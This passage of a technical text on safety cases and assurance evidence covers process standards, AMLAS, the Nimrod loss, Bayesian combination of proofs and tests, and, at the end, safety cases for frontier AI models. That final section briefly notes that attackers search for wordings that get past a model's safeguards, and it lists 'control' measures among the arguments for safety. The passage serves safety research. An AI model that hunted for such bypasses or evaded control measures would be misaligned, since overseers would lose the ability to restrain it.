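Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, identified more than 250 software engineering standards. They counted a standard as effective if using it properly improved the software cost-effectively. After considering the literature and carrying out a few small studies of company standards, they found no evidence that any existing standard was effective. They were more concerned that the wording of most standards made it impossible to determine whether they were effective.

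Fenton and Neil accept that process standards work in car manufacturing, where the product is standardised and production is repeatable. Most software is a new design, so success with the last program is much weaker evidence about the next one. For a learned component, copying the trained network into 3,000 cars is like manufacturing and can be checked by comparing each copy with the original. Training the network is design work, and two training runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting weights can produce networks that fail on different pedestrians.

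In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, still found "little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy" of standards for safety-critical software. They drew on a 2014 workshop about how to assess such standards. The usual reply is that aviation software has an excellent safety record and that its developers follow a standard. Graydon and Holloway give several reasons why this does not settle the matter:

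- Careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software, without the standard causing the safety. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would carry on building acceptably safe software without it.
- Nobody has measured the correlation. That would be hard, because standards change and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others.
- A standard that worked for older systems may not work for more complex or more autonomous ones.

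A controlled trial of whether a standard reduces dangerous faults would have to be very large. Suppose one project in ten delivers software with a dangerous fault, and a standard halves that share. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 435 projects that use the standard and 435 that do not. The researchers would also have to find the dangerous faults, some of which might stay hidden for years.

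The lack of evidence matters most when a standard links a process to a failure rate. At the highest integrity level of IEC 61508, a function that works continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates no lower than about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Process evidence would have to make up the remaining factor of at least 10,000, which Habli and colleagues call a "large inductive gap". They cite John McDermid's assessment, which he did not consider conclusive, that the evidence does not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate.

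Graydon and Holloway point out that a standard can still help in other ways, by preventing mistakes that caused past accidents, keeping incompetent firms out of the market, or giving certifiers the power to insist on a safer design. But rules based on past mistakes are the least likely to carry over to new technology. A ban on most backward jumps may have helped programmers who wrote assembly code, but it does not apply to most modern languages. Similarly, measuring which statements the tests execute is uninformative for neural networks.

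### What process evidence can establish

Habli and colleagues keep process evidence in the safety case but use it to show that the tests and proofs are trustworthy. Their example is an air-to-air missile whose software must not cause a premature launch. The evidence about one component consists of tests and a mathematical analysis of its possible states. Process evidence about the tests has to show that:

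- the testers were qualified and independent of the designers;
- the tests covered every defined safety requirement;
- the tests ran on the final code and on the hardware that the missile uses.

Process evidence for the analysis has to show that the engineers had the necessary mathematical skill and that their model matches how the software behaves when it runs.

Process evidence can also reveal mistakes that no test or proof of the software would catch. Suppose a team tests version 7 of a pedestrian detector, but a technician loads version 6 into the cars. The test results are correct but don't apply to the software in the cars. Only records of which images the developers used, and when, can show that the network was not trained on the test images. Restricting who may add training data also gives some protection against triggers planted in it.

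For these uses, the assessor only has to establish particular facts, such as whether the file in the car is the one the team tested, and does not need to know whether a standard works in general. Process evidence is therefore much stronger as support for other evidence than as a substitute for a measured failure rate.

### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to learned components. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, and developers can return to earlier stages when they find a problem. The safety case for the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK follows AMLAS and so has 34 items, one for each of the inputs and outputs that AMLAS labels from A to HH.

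| Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that apply to a trained model, and the results of checking them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and the results of checking the data |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of the decisions behind it, and internal test results |
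| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or proofs, and a log of the methods |
| 6. Deployment | Results of tests in the whole system, and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Every stage also produces part of the written argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template.

In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component must contribute to the system's safety. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement can be less strict if another sensor provides a backup. The safety case for the component assumes that these requirements are correct, so the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption.

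In the requirements stage, "correct position" becomes a rule about the boxes the detector draws around pedestrians. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that never draws a box would satisfy this rule, so the engineers also need a limit on missed pedestrians. Proving or testing the box rule alone would not reveal that this limit was missing. AMLAS therefore requires engineers to check the requirements against the system and its environment before relying on them.

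In the data stage, developers specify what the data must contain, collect it and check it for gaps. They train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data, because they might otherwise tune the model to those examples.

Developers use the log from the learning stage to record why they chose one model over another. This is often a trade-off, since one model may be better at recognising one class and worse at another. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that decides how urgently patients with eye disease need to see a specialist. On the test cases it misclassified urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one human specialist did so 20 times. Overall accuracy would not show this difference, although this kind of mistake is particularly dangerous.

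In the verification stage of AMLAS, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by at least one method. AMLAS does not rank testing and formal verification, so they may use either or both, as long as they justify the choice. Testers have to show that the test data cover a sufficient range of operating conditions and that the test platform is representative of the real one. Engineers who use formal verification have to show that the formal property expresses the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the network.

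This freedom suits learned components, but it makes the justification for the chosen method very important, because a developer could choose whichever method is most likely to give a good result. Hawkins and colleagues list a test method based on neuron coverage among their examples of verification evidence, although experiments have found that high neuron coverage is a poor sign of thorough testing. An assessor should therefore not accept a method just because it appears in the guidance.

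In the deployment stage, engineers test the component as part of the complete system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with a road-sign detector that may read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, the car could brake sharply on the main carriageway. The detector would still pass a test that checked only whether it had read the sign correctly.

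AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues say their work is not primarily about large language models. They report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. These uses show that the method is usable, but not that components developed with it fail less often.

### The SCSC-153B objectives

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, lists 44 objectives for autonomous systems in its guidance document SCSC-153B. Nineteen concern the learned computation and the software and hardware that run it, 11 concern how the surrounding system tolerates errors and changes, and 14 concern the complete vehicle or other platform.

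AMLAS gives more detailed instructions for building the argument about one component, while SCSC-153B covers more of what happens around that component. One of SCSC-153B's objectives is that the system should place only reasonable safety-related demands on people. Another is that the computation should behave appropriately before, during and after any adaptation. Both objectives are relevant to Waymo's school-bus incidents, in which a software update introduced a fault and a remote assistant later gave a car the wrong answer.

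Like AMLAS, SCSC-153B does not rank testing and analysis. Developers need more evidence for each objective when a system is more critical, but they are not allowed to drop an objective because a system is less critical. When it is unclear how much evidence is enough, the Safety Critical Systems Club advises developers to record plausible techniques they did not use and explain why. This is useful because an assessor who sees only what a team did can easily overlook what it left out.

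The objectives do not cover staff competence, which the club leaves to each organisation's general safety management. The club also says the objectives are based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

### What current rules and standards accept

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products from the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, and its third edition came out in 2023. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case, and lists the subjects the case has to cover. It sets no minimum test mileage or pass mark for driving, so the developer has to justify how much the case relies on analysis, simulation and road tests. The developer also has to choose in-service measurements that could show that a claim in the case is false.

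ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements the existing car standards on malfunctions and on functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. Developers must present an assurance argument, which can draw on both tests and analysis. Much of the document concerns the process of specifying, collecting and checking data. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

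In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "learning assurance" for controlled steps that cover data, training and verification. Its concept paper of March 2024 gives process a large role because engineers cannot trace each requirement to particular lines of code in a trained network. Under the paper, engineers also have to test the model on independent data and show that it is stable, using formal methods if they choose. The agency published more detailed proposals for public comment in November 2025. Neither the concept paper nor the proposals are binding.

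The UN rules on driverless vehicles will have more direct legal force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The required simulation, track and road tests do not include formal analysis, though a manufacturer could presumably include a proof in its safety case.

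WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the safety management system must undergo an audit and that simulators must meet credibility criteria. The car must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Waymo's published comparison with average drivers does not show that its cars meet this standard.

The rules exist in two versions because the countries belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle from one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement implements such rules through its own regulatory process.

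An official of the responsible UN working party gave the January 2027 start date for the rules, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, whereas WAM reported in June 2026 that they would enter into force in about a month. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the guidance should help authorities apply the rules consistently and that the working party expected a refined version in September.

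The British defence guidance reportedly ranked proof above testing, but none of these four sets of rules and guidance does. The four rely heavily on process and on an assessor's judgement of the whole argument. Differences between assessors matter more under mutual recognition, because if one authority accepts a safety case that another would have rejected, the manufacturer can sell the car in both countries.

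### How consistently experts judge

Little direct evidence exists on how consistently experts judge safety arguments. Studying this question involves obstacles that Graydon and Holloway describe for research on standards: companies keep their data confidential, and suitable participants are hard to recruit. Students are easier to find than professional assessors but may judge arguments differently.

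The European ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, had seven teams analyse the risks of the same ammonia store. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely. Many safety arguments contain such estimates, although estimating a frequency is not the same as assessing an argument.

A study of assessors would need to look beyond how often they agree, because two assessors who accept most arguments will often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each read the same 100 safety arguments, accept 90 and reject 10. They would agree on about 82 if each had chosen the 10 rejections at random. If they agree on 86, they both reject only 3 of the arguments, so each assessor accepts 7 of the 10 that the other considers inadequate.

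Even perfect agreement among assessors would not show that they are right. A better experiment would be to plant known flaws in realistic safety arguments and count how many each assessor finds. It should also include sound arguments, because an assessor who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Habli and colleagues accept that judging most safety arguments is subjective, because even good evidence makes the conclusion only probable. They think it important that those who present an argument and those who read it can agree that it is sufficient. This is a reasonable aim when readers examine the argument critically, but agreement means little if everyone shares a mistaken assumption.

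### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

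Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to confirm what people already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not disclose this at the meetings where it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

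The project could still have passed a simple process check, because it had a contractor, an independent adviser, a list of hazards, written reports and acceptance meetings. Records of these activities showed only that they had taken place. To learn whether the work was done properly, an assessor would have had to read the reports and trace some of the hazards to the evidence that was supposed to resolve them.

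The 30 years of service were also weaker evidence than they seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, 30 years without a fire of this kind would by themselves give only an even chance of another 30 without one, and only if the aircraft stayed the same. But engineers had added air-to-air refuelling to the Nimrod during the 1980s. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Flights before the change could not have revealed this danger.

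Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain a system to do more of the work on its safety case, because they know the system best. A new name alone will not make anyone look harder for hazards. A customer can check how thorough the search was by asking which new hazards the analysis found and what the engineers changed as a result. If it found no new hazards and led to no changes, the customer should have an independent reviewer re-examine a sample of the hazards before accepting the safety case.

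## How different kinds of evidence are combined

The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case shared a mistaken belief, so their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion. Items of evidence can also share a mistake. A second item adds most when it could still be right even if the first is wrong.

### Why a proof and a test make a good pair

Suppose a braking system passes 30,000 trials, and there is a 5% chance that the test oracle is faulty and overlooks failures. Another 30,000 trials with the same oracle make it less likely that the system passed by luck, but the chance of a faulty oracle is still 5%. A proof does not use the oracle, though it may have other flaws. If there is a 5% chance that the proof is worthless, and this is independent of whether the oracle is faulty, the chance that both the tests and the proof are worthless is 0.25%.

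A proof can cover rare inputs that random tests miss, while tests can exercise the compiler and hardware, which the proof may leave out. Each can also expose a mistake in the other. For example, a single failed test would show that a proof of complete correctness is wrong somewhere.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare supporting a claim with diverse arguments to building a system from several different designs. According to *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), the British defence standard 00-55 suggested using two arguments, one based on proof and the other on statistical testing.

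The benefit of combining a proof with tests depends on their independence, which is hard to achieve because engineers usually derive both the proof's specification and the test oracle from the same requirements. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being worthless, and 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a possible error in the requirements that would make both worthless. The chance that both are worthless is then just over 4%, about 16 times what it would be if their problems were independent.

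A robustness proof and an accuracy test for a neural network often rely on the same labels, so a labelling error can undermine both. If the labellers overlooked a pedestrian behind a tree, the test counts the network's failure to detect him as correct, and the proof shows only that the network will also miss him in slightly altered images.

### The nuclear regulator's two-part approach

The UK nuclear regulator asks for two bodies of evidence about safety software. The first, "production excellence", covers how well the supplier specified, built and tested the software. The second, "independent confidence-building", comes from people outside the supplier.

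*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) quotes the regulator's 2006 principles on the second part. An independent team should check the final version of the software, preferably by diverse methods, and examine both the product and the way the supplier produced it. The test programme should also be assessed independently. If the production process had weaknesses, the remedy has to target those weaknesses. For example, if the supplier had skipped its code reviews, someone would have to examine the code, and auditing the supplier's training records would not help.

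Having an independent team check the software protects well against a supplier's carelessness or optimism, but less well against wrong requirements, because a team that checks against the supplier's own requirements can repeat the supplier's mistake.

The principles draw on the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its main protection system relied on software and was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler protection system that used no software. The regulators accepted the new figure based on the production process and extensive static analysis. Engineers ran a large set of representative tests only after the reactor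 had been licensed, and the results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues report that some of the reasoning at Sizewell was roughly that being reasonably confident of one in 10,000 made it acceptable to claim one in 1,000 and treat it as true. But nobody had said what level of confidence "reasonably confident" meant, or what level the regulator needed. A study group that met after the licensing suggested that developers should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", a rule that Menon and colleagues later applied to gaps in evidence.

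### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright calculated what a second line of argument adds to the claim that an imaginary system, which must act on demand, fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One line of argument is a successful proof that the system meets its specification, and the other is a long series of trials without a failure. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. They made two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong and that the trials always pass if the oracle, which judges the result of each trial, is wrong.

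Two of their examples, each with 4,602 successful trials, left these doubts about the claim:

| Relation between the errors | Proof alone | Trials alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle is less likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| The oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

Someone who simply multiplied the two doubts in the first row would get 1.4%, a third of the correct figure. Littlewood and Wright use the first example to show that a second line of argument can help considerably, but its assumptions are generous. The oracle has a 29% chance of being wrong when the specification is wrong, and a 62% chance when the specification is right. The second row seems closer to practice, and there the proof removes only about a sixth of the doubt that the trials left. (The examples also differ in other ways,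 so the relation between the errors does not explain the whole difference.)

They also found a set of beliefs for which adding a successful proof to successful trials makes an expert less confident. This expert is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that if it is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too. The expert also thinks that about 80% of such systems meet the claim, although fewer than 1% have no faults at all. The table applies these beliefs to a million imaginary projects:

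| Evidence | Projects with this evidence | Of these, systems that do not meet the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000,000 | 199,900 | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 8,800 | 300 | 96.6% |
| 10,006 successful trials | 782,000 | 290 | 99.96% |
| Both | 8,800 | 290 | 96.7% |

After the trials, about 290 bad systems remain among 782,000. Nearly all of them have both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, so the trials could not expose them. Most of the good systems have a tiny fault that hardly ever causes a failure but would make a sound proof attempt fail. A successful proof therefore rules out about 99% of the good systems. It rules out almost none of the bad ones, because in this model any system can pass a proof against a wrong specification. As a result, bad systems make up 3.3% of those that remain after the proof, up from 0.04% before it.

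The expert did not expect the proof to succeed, so its success makes a wrong specification much more likely. A wrong specification suggests that the oracle is also wrong, which undermines the trials as well.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such extreme beliefs, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. The size of the effect also depends on the pessimistic assumption about wrong specifications. In practice, attempts to prove a system correct against a wrong specification often fail, and the failure may reveal the error. But the mechanism is plausible, and an assessor who finds a successful proof surprising should check the specification before relying on the result.

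A long series of successful trials can be suspicious for the same reason. In another of their examples, 17,921 trials without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 67%, because a broken oracle becomes a likely explanation. Testers can guard against this by feeding the oracle wrong outputs and checking that it rejects them.

### Turning confidence into a failure probability

Bishop and colleagues examined whether the reasoning at Sizewell could ever be sound. Suppose an assessor is confident, with probability 1 − x, that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

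(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 99% confident of one failure in 100,000 demands cannot justify a claim of even one in 1,000. The formula gives about 0.01, ten times too high, because the 1% doubt accounts for almost all of the result. To justify one in 1,000, the assessor could be 99.95% confident of one in 2,000 (0.0005 + 0.0005 − 0.00000025 is just under 0.001) or 99.91% confident of one in 10,000. Even if the assessor is confident of a much lower probability of failure, the doubt must be less than one in 1,000, and few assessors could defend so little doubt on judgement alone.

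Successful demands help quickly, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. Here the assessor starts with 99% confidence in one failure per 2,000 demands:

| Demands passed | Worst-case chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

The worst-case failure probability never falls below 0.0005, even after a million successes. The assessor said only that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, so the calculation must allow for it being exactly 0.0005.

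Conservative Bayesian inference updates a belief with Bayes' theorem and assumes the least favourable possibility for anything the assessor did not specify.

### Adding a belief that there are no faults

The worst case can fall further if the assessor has some reason, such as a proof, to believe that the system has no faults. For example, a proof might justify 90% belief that the system has no faults, and the system might then pass 1,000 demands.

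If the system does have faults, let z be its probability of failure on demand. The chance of passing all 1,000 demands is

0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰,

because a system without faults always passes. The chance of passing all 1,000 and then failing on the next is 0.1 · z · (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of failure on the next demand, given the 1,000 successes:

0.1 · z · (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰].

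Nobody knows z, so the assessor looks for the value that gives the worst result:

| z | Chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.000039 |
| One in 100 | 0.00000005 |

A system that fails on one demand in 100 would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that fails very rarely is unlikely to fail on the next demand. The worst value of z lies between these, close to one in 1,000, and gives a probability of about 0.00004 that the system fails on the next demand. Bishop and colleagues prove that spreading the belief over several values of z cannot make the result worse.

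By themselves, 1,000 successful trials show only that the failure probability is below about 0.003, at 95% confidence. Belief that the system has no faults helps even more with long-term claims. On test results alone, a system that has passed 1,000 demands may have only an even chance of passing another 1,000. But if an assessor is 90% sure that the system has no faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. For long-term claims, the assessor should therefore use the 90% directly, because treating 0.00004 as the true failure probability would give only a 2% chance of surviving 100,000 demands.

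These results assume a perfect oracle and test demands that represent real use. If the assessor doubts the oracle, successful trials may no longer raise confidence, as in Littlewood and Wright's example.

### Could anyone justify the 90% for a neural network?

A network that recognises pedestrians is almost certainly not free of faults, because developers normally measure an error rate above zero. The requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system, allow its network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

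Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker kind of perfection. They divide a network's error into three parts:

- error that no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about what an image shows;
- error because even the best network of the chosen design falls short of the best possible classifier;
- error because training did not find the best network of that design.

Developers can reduce the second and third parts, so an assessor might have some confidence that both are zero. That would not imply a failure probability of zero, because the first part, unavoidable error, remains. If unavoidable error affects one image in 1,000, no amount of testing can justify claiming a lower failure probability.

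Zhao and colleagues also show how a proof could support a belief in a low failure rate. In their example, inputs are points on a line, and the network's answer is proved to stay the same throughout certain stretches of it. If these stretches cover 99.9% of the line, all inputs are equally likely, and the answer is correct throughout each stretch, then the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The assessor still has to estimate the chance that the proof tool is faulty or that some stretch contains inputs with different correct answers. They acknowledge that estimating this rigorously is an open problem. For camera images, an even bigger obstacle is that such proofs cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

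Freedom from faults is easier to argue for small control networks, but proofs of a few properties do not establish it. The ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks do not specify the right advice in many other situations. An assessor could reasonably have high confidence in the proved properties and much lower confidence in the network as a whole.

The 90% is more realistic for a simple monitor placed around the network. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues analyse only software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Even for such software, the belief must cover the specification and the connections to other software as well as the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found faults in the specification, the connections to other software or the proof tools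 of each one.

Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues report in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* (1998) that a good record with similar products raises confidence in a new product only modestly. An assessor must start with very strong beliefs to end up with great trust in the new product.

### Assurance 2.0

Conservative Bayesian inference needs an assessor who can put a number on a belief. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, leaves numbers until last. As they describe it in Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, an assessment has three stages:

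1. Assessors check that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence and the reasoning behind each step are sound.
2. They look for defeaters, and must either refute each one or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk.
3. If it would be useful, they estimate numerical confidence in what remains.

The first two stages are meant to produce an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. Some uncertainty remains, because sensors still fail at random and assessors may have some doubt about whether the evidence is conclusive.

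The method separates what an item of evidence is from what it means. Suppose the tests of a conventional program achieved a certain level of code coverage, which is a measured fact. The useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code, and the step from the measurement to that claim needs its own justification. It may also depend on a condition, such as that the team measured coverage on the compiled program. Bloomfield and Rushby record these conditions in separate "sideclaims" because doubts often arise about them.

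Assessors judge whether evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one by comparing how probable the evidence would be in each case. Suppose 95% of safe networks and 90% of unsafe ones would reach high neuron coverage. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, so high coverage is almost no evidence of safety. If 95% of safe networks but only 5% of unsafe ones would pass a driving test, the ratio is 19, and passing is strong evidence of safety.

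Assessors cannot refute a defeater that nobody has thought of, such as the row-hammer attack before its discovery. "Indefeasible" therefore has to mean that a thorough search by well-informed people left no credible doubt, and the safety case should describe who searched and how.

The standard may be impossible to meet for perception in open traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby's own argument about learned world models implies that a safety case relying on such a model would contain a credible doubt that nobody can remove.

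### Uncertainty in arguments about machine learning

More testing removes only some kinds of doubt. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, sort uncertainty into four levels. For a pedestrian detector, they could look like this:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Sensor noise varies from image to image |
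| 2 | Statistical estimates | The measured miss rate is 2%, give or take 0.5 percentage points |
| 3 | Completeness and validity of the evidence | The test images may not represent the roads where the car will drive |
| 4 | Knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work | Some dangerous situation may exist that nobody has thought of |

Numbers work well at the first two levels. At the third, assessors can still express a subjective probability. At the fourth, they can no longer give reliable numbers and can at best rank their knowledge as better or worse.

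Four times as many test images would roughly halve the margin of error at level 2, but would not reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4 if they came from the same streets. Burton and Herd point out that assurance of machine learning is particularly sensitive to these two levels. They describe the problem as a gap of unknown size between the failure rate developers estimate and the one that occurs in use. For instance, a simple estimate treats all test samples as equally likely, although some situations are more common than others in real traffic.

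The requirements can also be uncertain. Developers cannot directly measure whether a neural network will avoid collisions, so they measure properties such as its miss rate and robustness and assume that good values will prevent collisions. Statistical tests of the miss rate cannot show whether this assumption is correct.

Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument needs quantitative evidence, qualitative reasoning and continued refinement after release. Searching for defeaters fits well in such an argument because many doubts at level 3 can be stated plainly and investigated, such as "the test images contain no open umbrellas". At level 4, a road trial or an incident may be the first sign that nobody had raised such a doubt.

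### Should a safety case put a number on confidence?

Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. According to Nešić et al. (2021), these methods are meant to let assessors treat a claim as true if the result exceeds a threshold set in advance. But NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway found that published methods can give implausible results.

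For example, a method might average the confidence in ten items. If nine of them score 99% and the tenth turns out to be false, the average is still 89%, although the whole argument may depend on the false item.

Multiplying confidence figures can reward developers for supplying less evidence. SMIRK's safety case has 34 items. If assessors were 99% confident in each, multiplying the figures would give 71%, and deleting half the items would raise the result to 84%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either multiplying the figures or adding up the doubts, which would give 66% confidence here. They no longer recommend either method for general use because the results are always very low for the top claim and hardly depend on the actual argument.

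Methods that ignore dependence between bodies of evidence can produce dangerously optimistic results. Fenton and colleagues rejected Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence without full probabilities, partly because it could not account for this dependence. They chose Bayesian networks, which make assumptions visible and easier to audit. Littlewood and Wright agree that these networks are useful, but warn against trusting their numerical results. They found the behaviour of even their own six-variable network surprisingly hard to understand. Working out the formulas showed them that favourable evidence could lower confidence, which they believe ordinary numerical use of the network would not have revealed.

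In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway with a new method that takes account of why a step in the argument has several supporting claims. It treats claims that cover different circumstances differently from claims that address the same circumstance in diverse ways. With the second kind, confidence can rise from one level of the argument to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the method, but this is their own assessment, and a method that avoids known counterexamples can still give wrong answers if assessors supply poor estimates.

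Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the use of numbers in general. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate a score only after the logical checks and the search for defeaters, so that a high score cannot compensate for a broken argument.

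This order seems right, and it also limits the harm when developers use scores to choose their evidence. Standish, for example, built a tool that represents judgements about evidence in fuzzy logic, which allows partial truth. The tool then searches automatically for efficient combinations of evidence. If the scoring formula has a flaw, the search may well find combinations that score highly only because of it.

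Numbers are most useful for showing which judgement a decision depends on. In the example with 1,000 successful demands, lowering the belief in freedom from faults from 90% to 50% raises the worst-case chance of failure from 0.00004 to about 0.00028. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, the system is acceptable at 90% but not at 50%, so the assessor should examine the grounds for the 90% before asking for more tests.

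## Evidence for the safety of general-purpose AI models

An assessor can ask whether a braking system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 because the system has a known purpose, but the large language models behind products like ChatGPT have too many uses for an equivalent question. People use a single model to write letters, interpret blood tests and run programs on their computers, and they keep finding new uses after its release.

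Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, nevertheless proposed that developers write safety cases for such models. They narrowed the top claim to the model being unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and described four kinds of argument for it:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe.
- Control: measures around the model would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
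- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that a much more powerful system is safe.

Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketched what early safety cases for the most capable models might look like. The operating context for these cases is widespread release, in which many users interact with the model in an open-ended way. That context is far vaguer than the "given application" and environment in the defence ministry's definition. A case that claims only that there will be no catastrophe is easier to make, but it does not cover everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

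### Why the evidence is mostly tests

A proof of safety requires a specification, and nobody has written one for a model that answers almost any question. The guaranteed safe AI approach would also require a mathematical model of how those answers affect the world.

A failure rate is valid only for a given operational profile, the mix of requests a model receives, and this can change overnight when someone publishes a new way to use the model. Some users are also attackers, who deliberately look for requests that get past the model's safeguards. If one wording in a million does so, a test of 30,000 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing all of them. An attacker whose program tries a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then share it.

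Developers have largely avoided these difficulties by testing what a model can do. If it cannot help anyone build a weapon, how people phrase their requests does not matter. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that AI companies implicitly rely on low test scores to justify safety.

### The inability argument in full

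In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to argue explicitly that a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary ability, even without safeguards. They set no numerical limit on the risk because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate one for frontier models.

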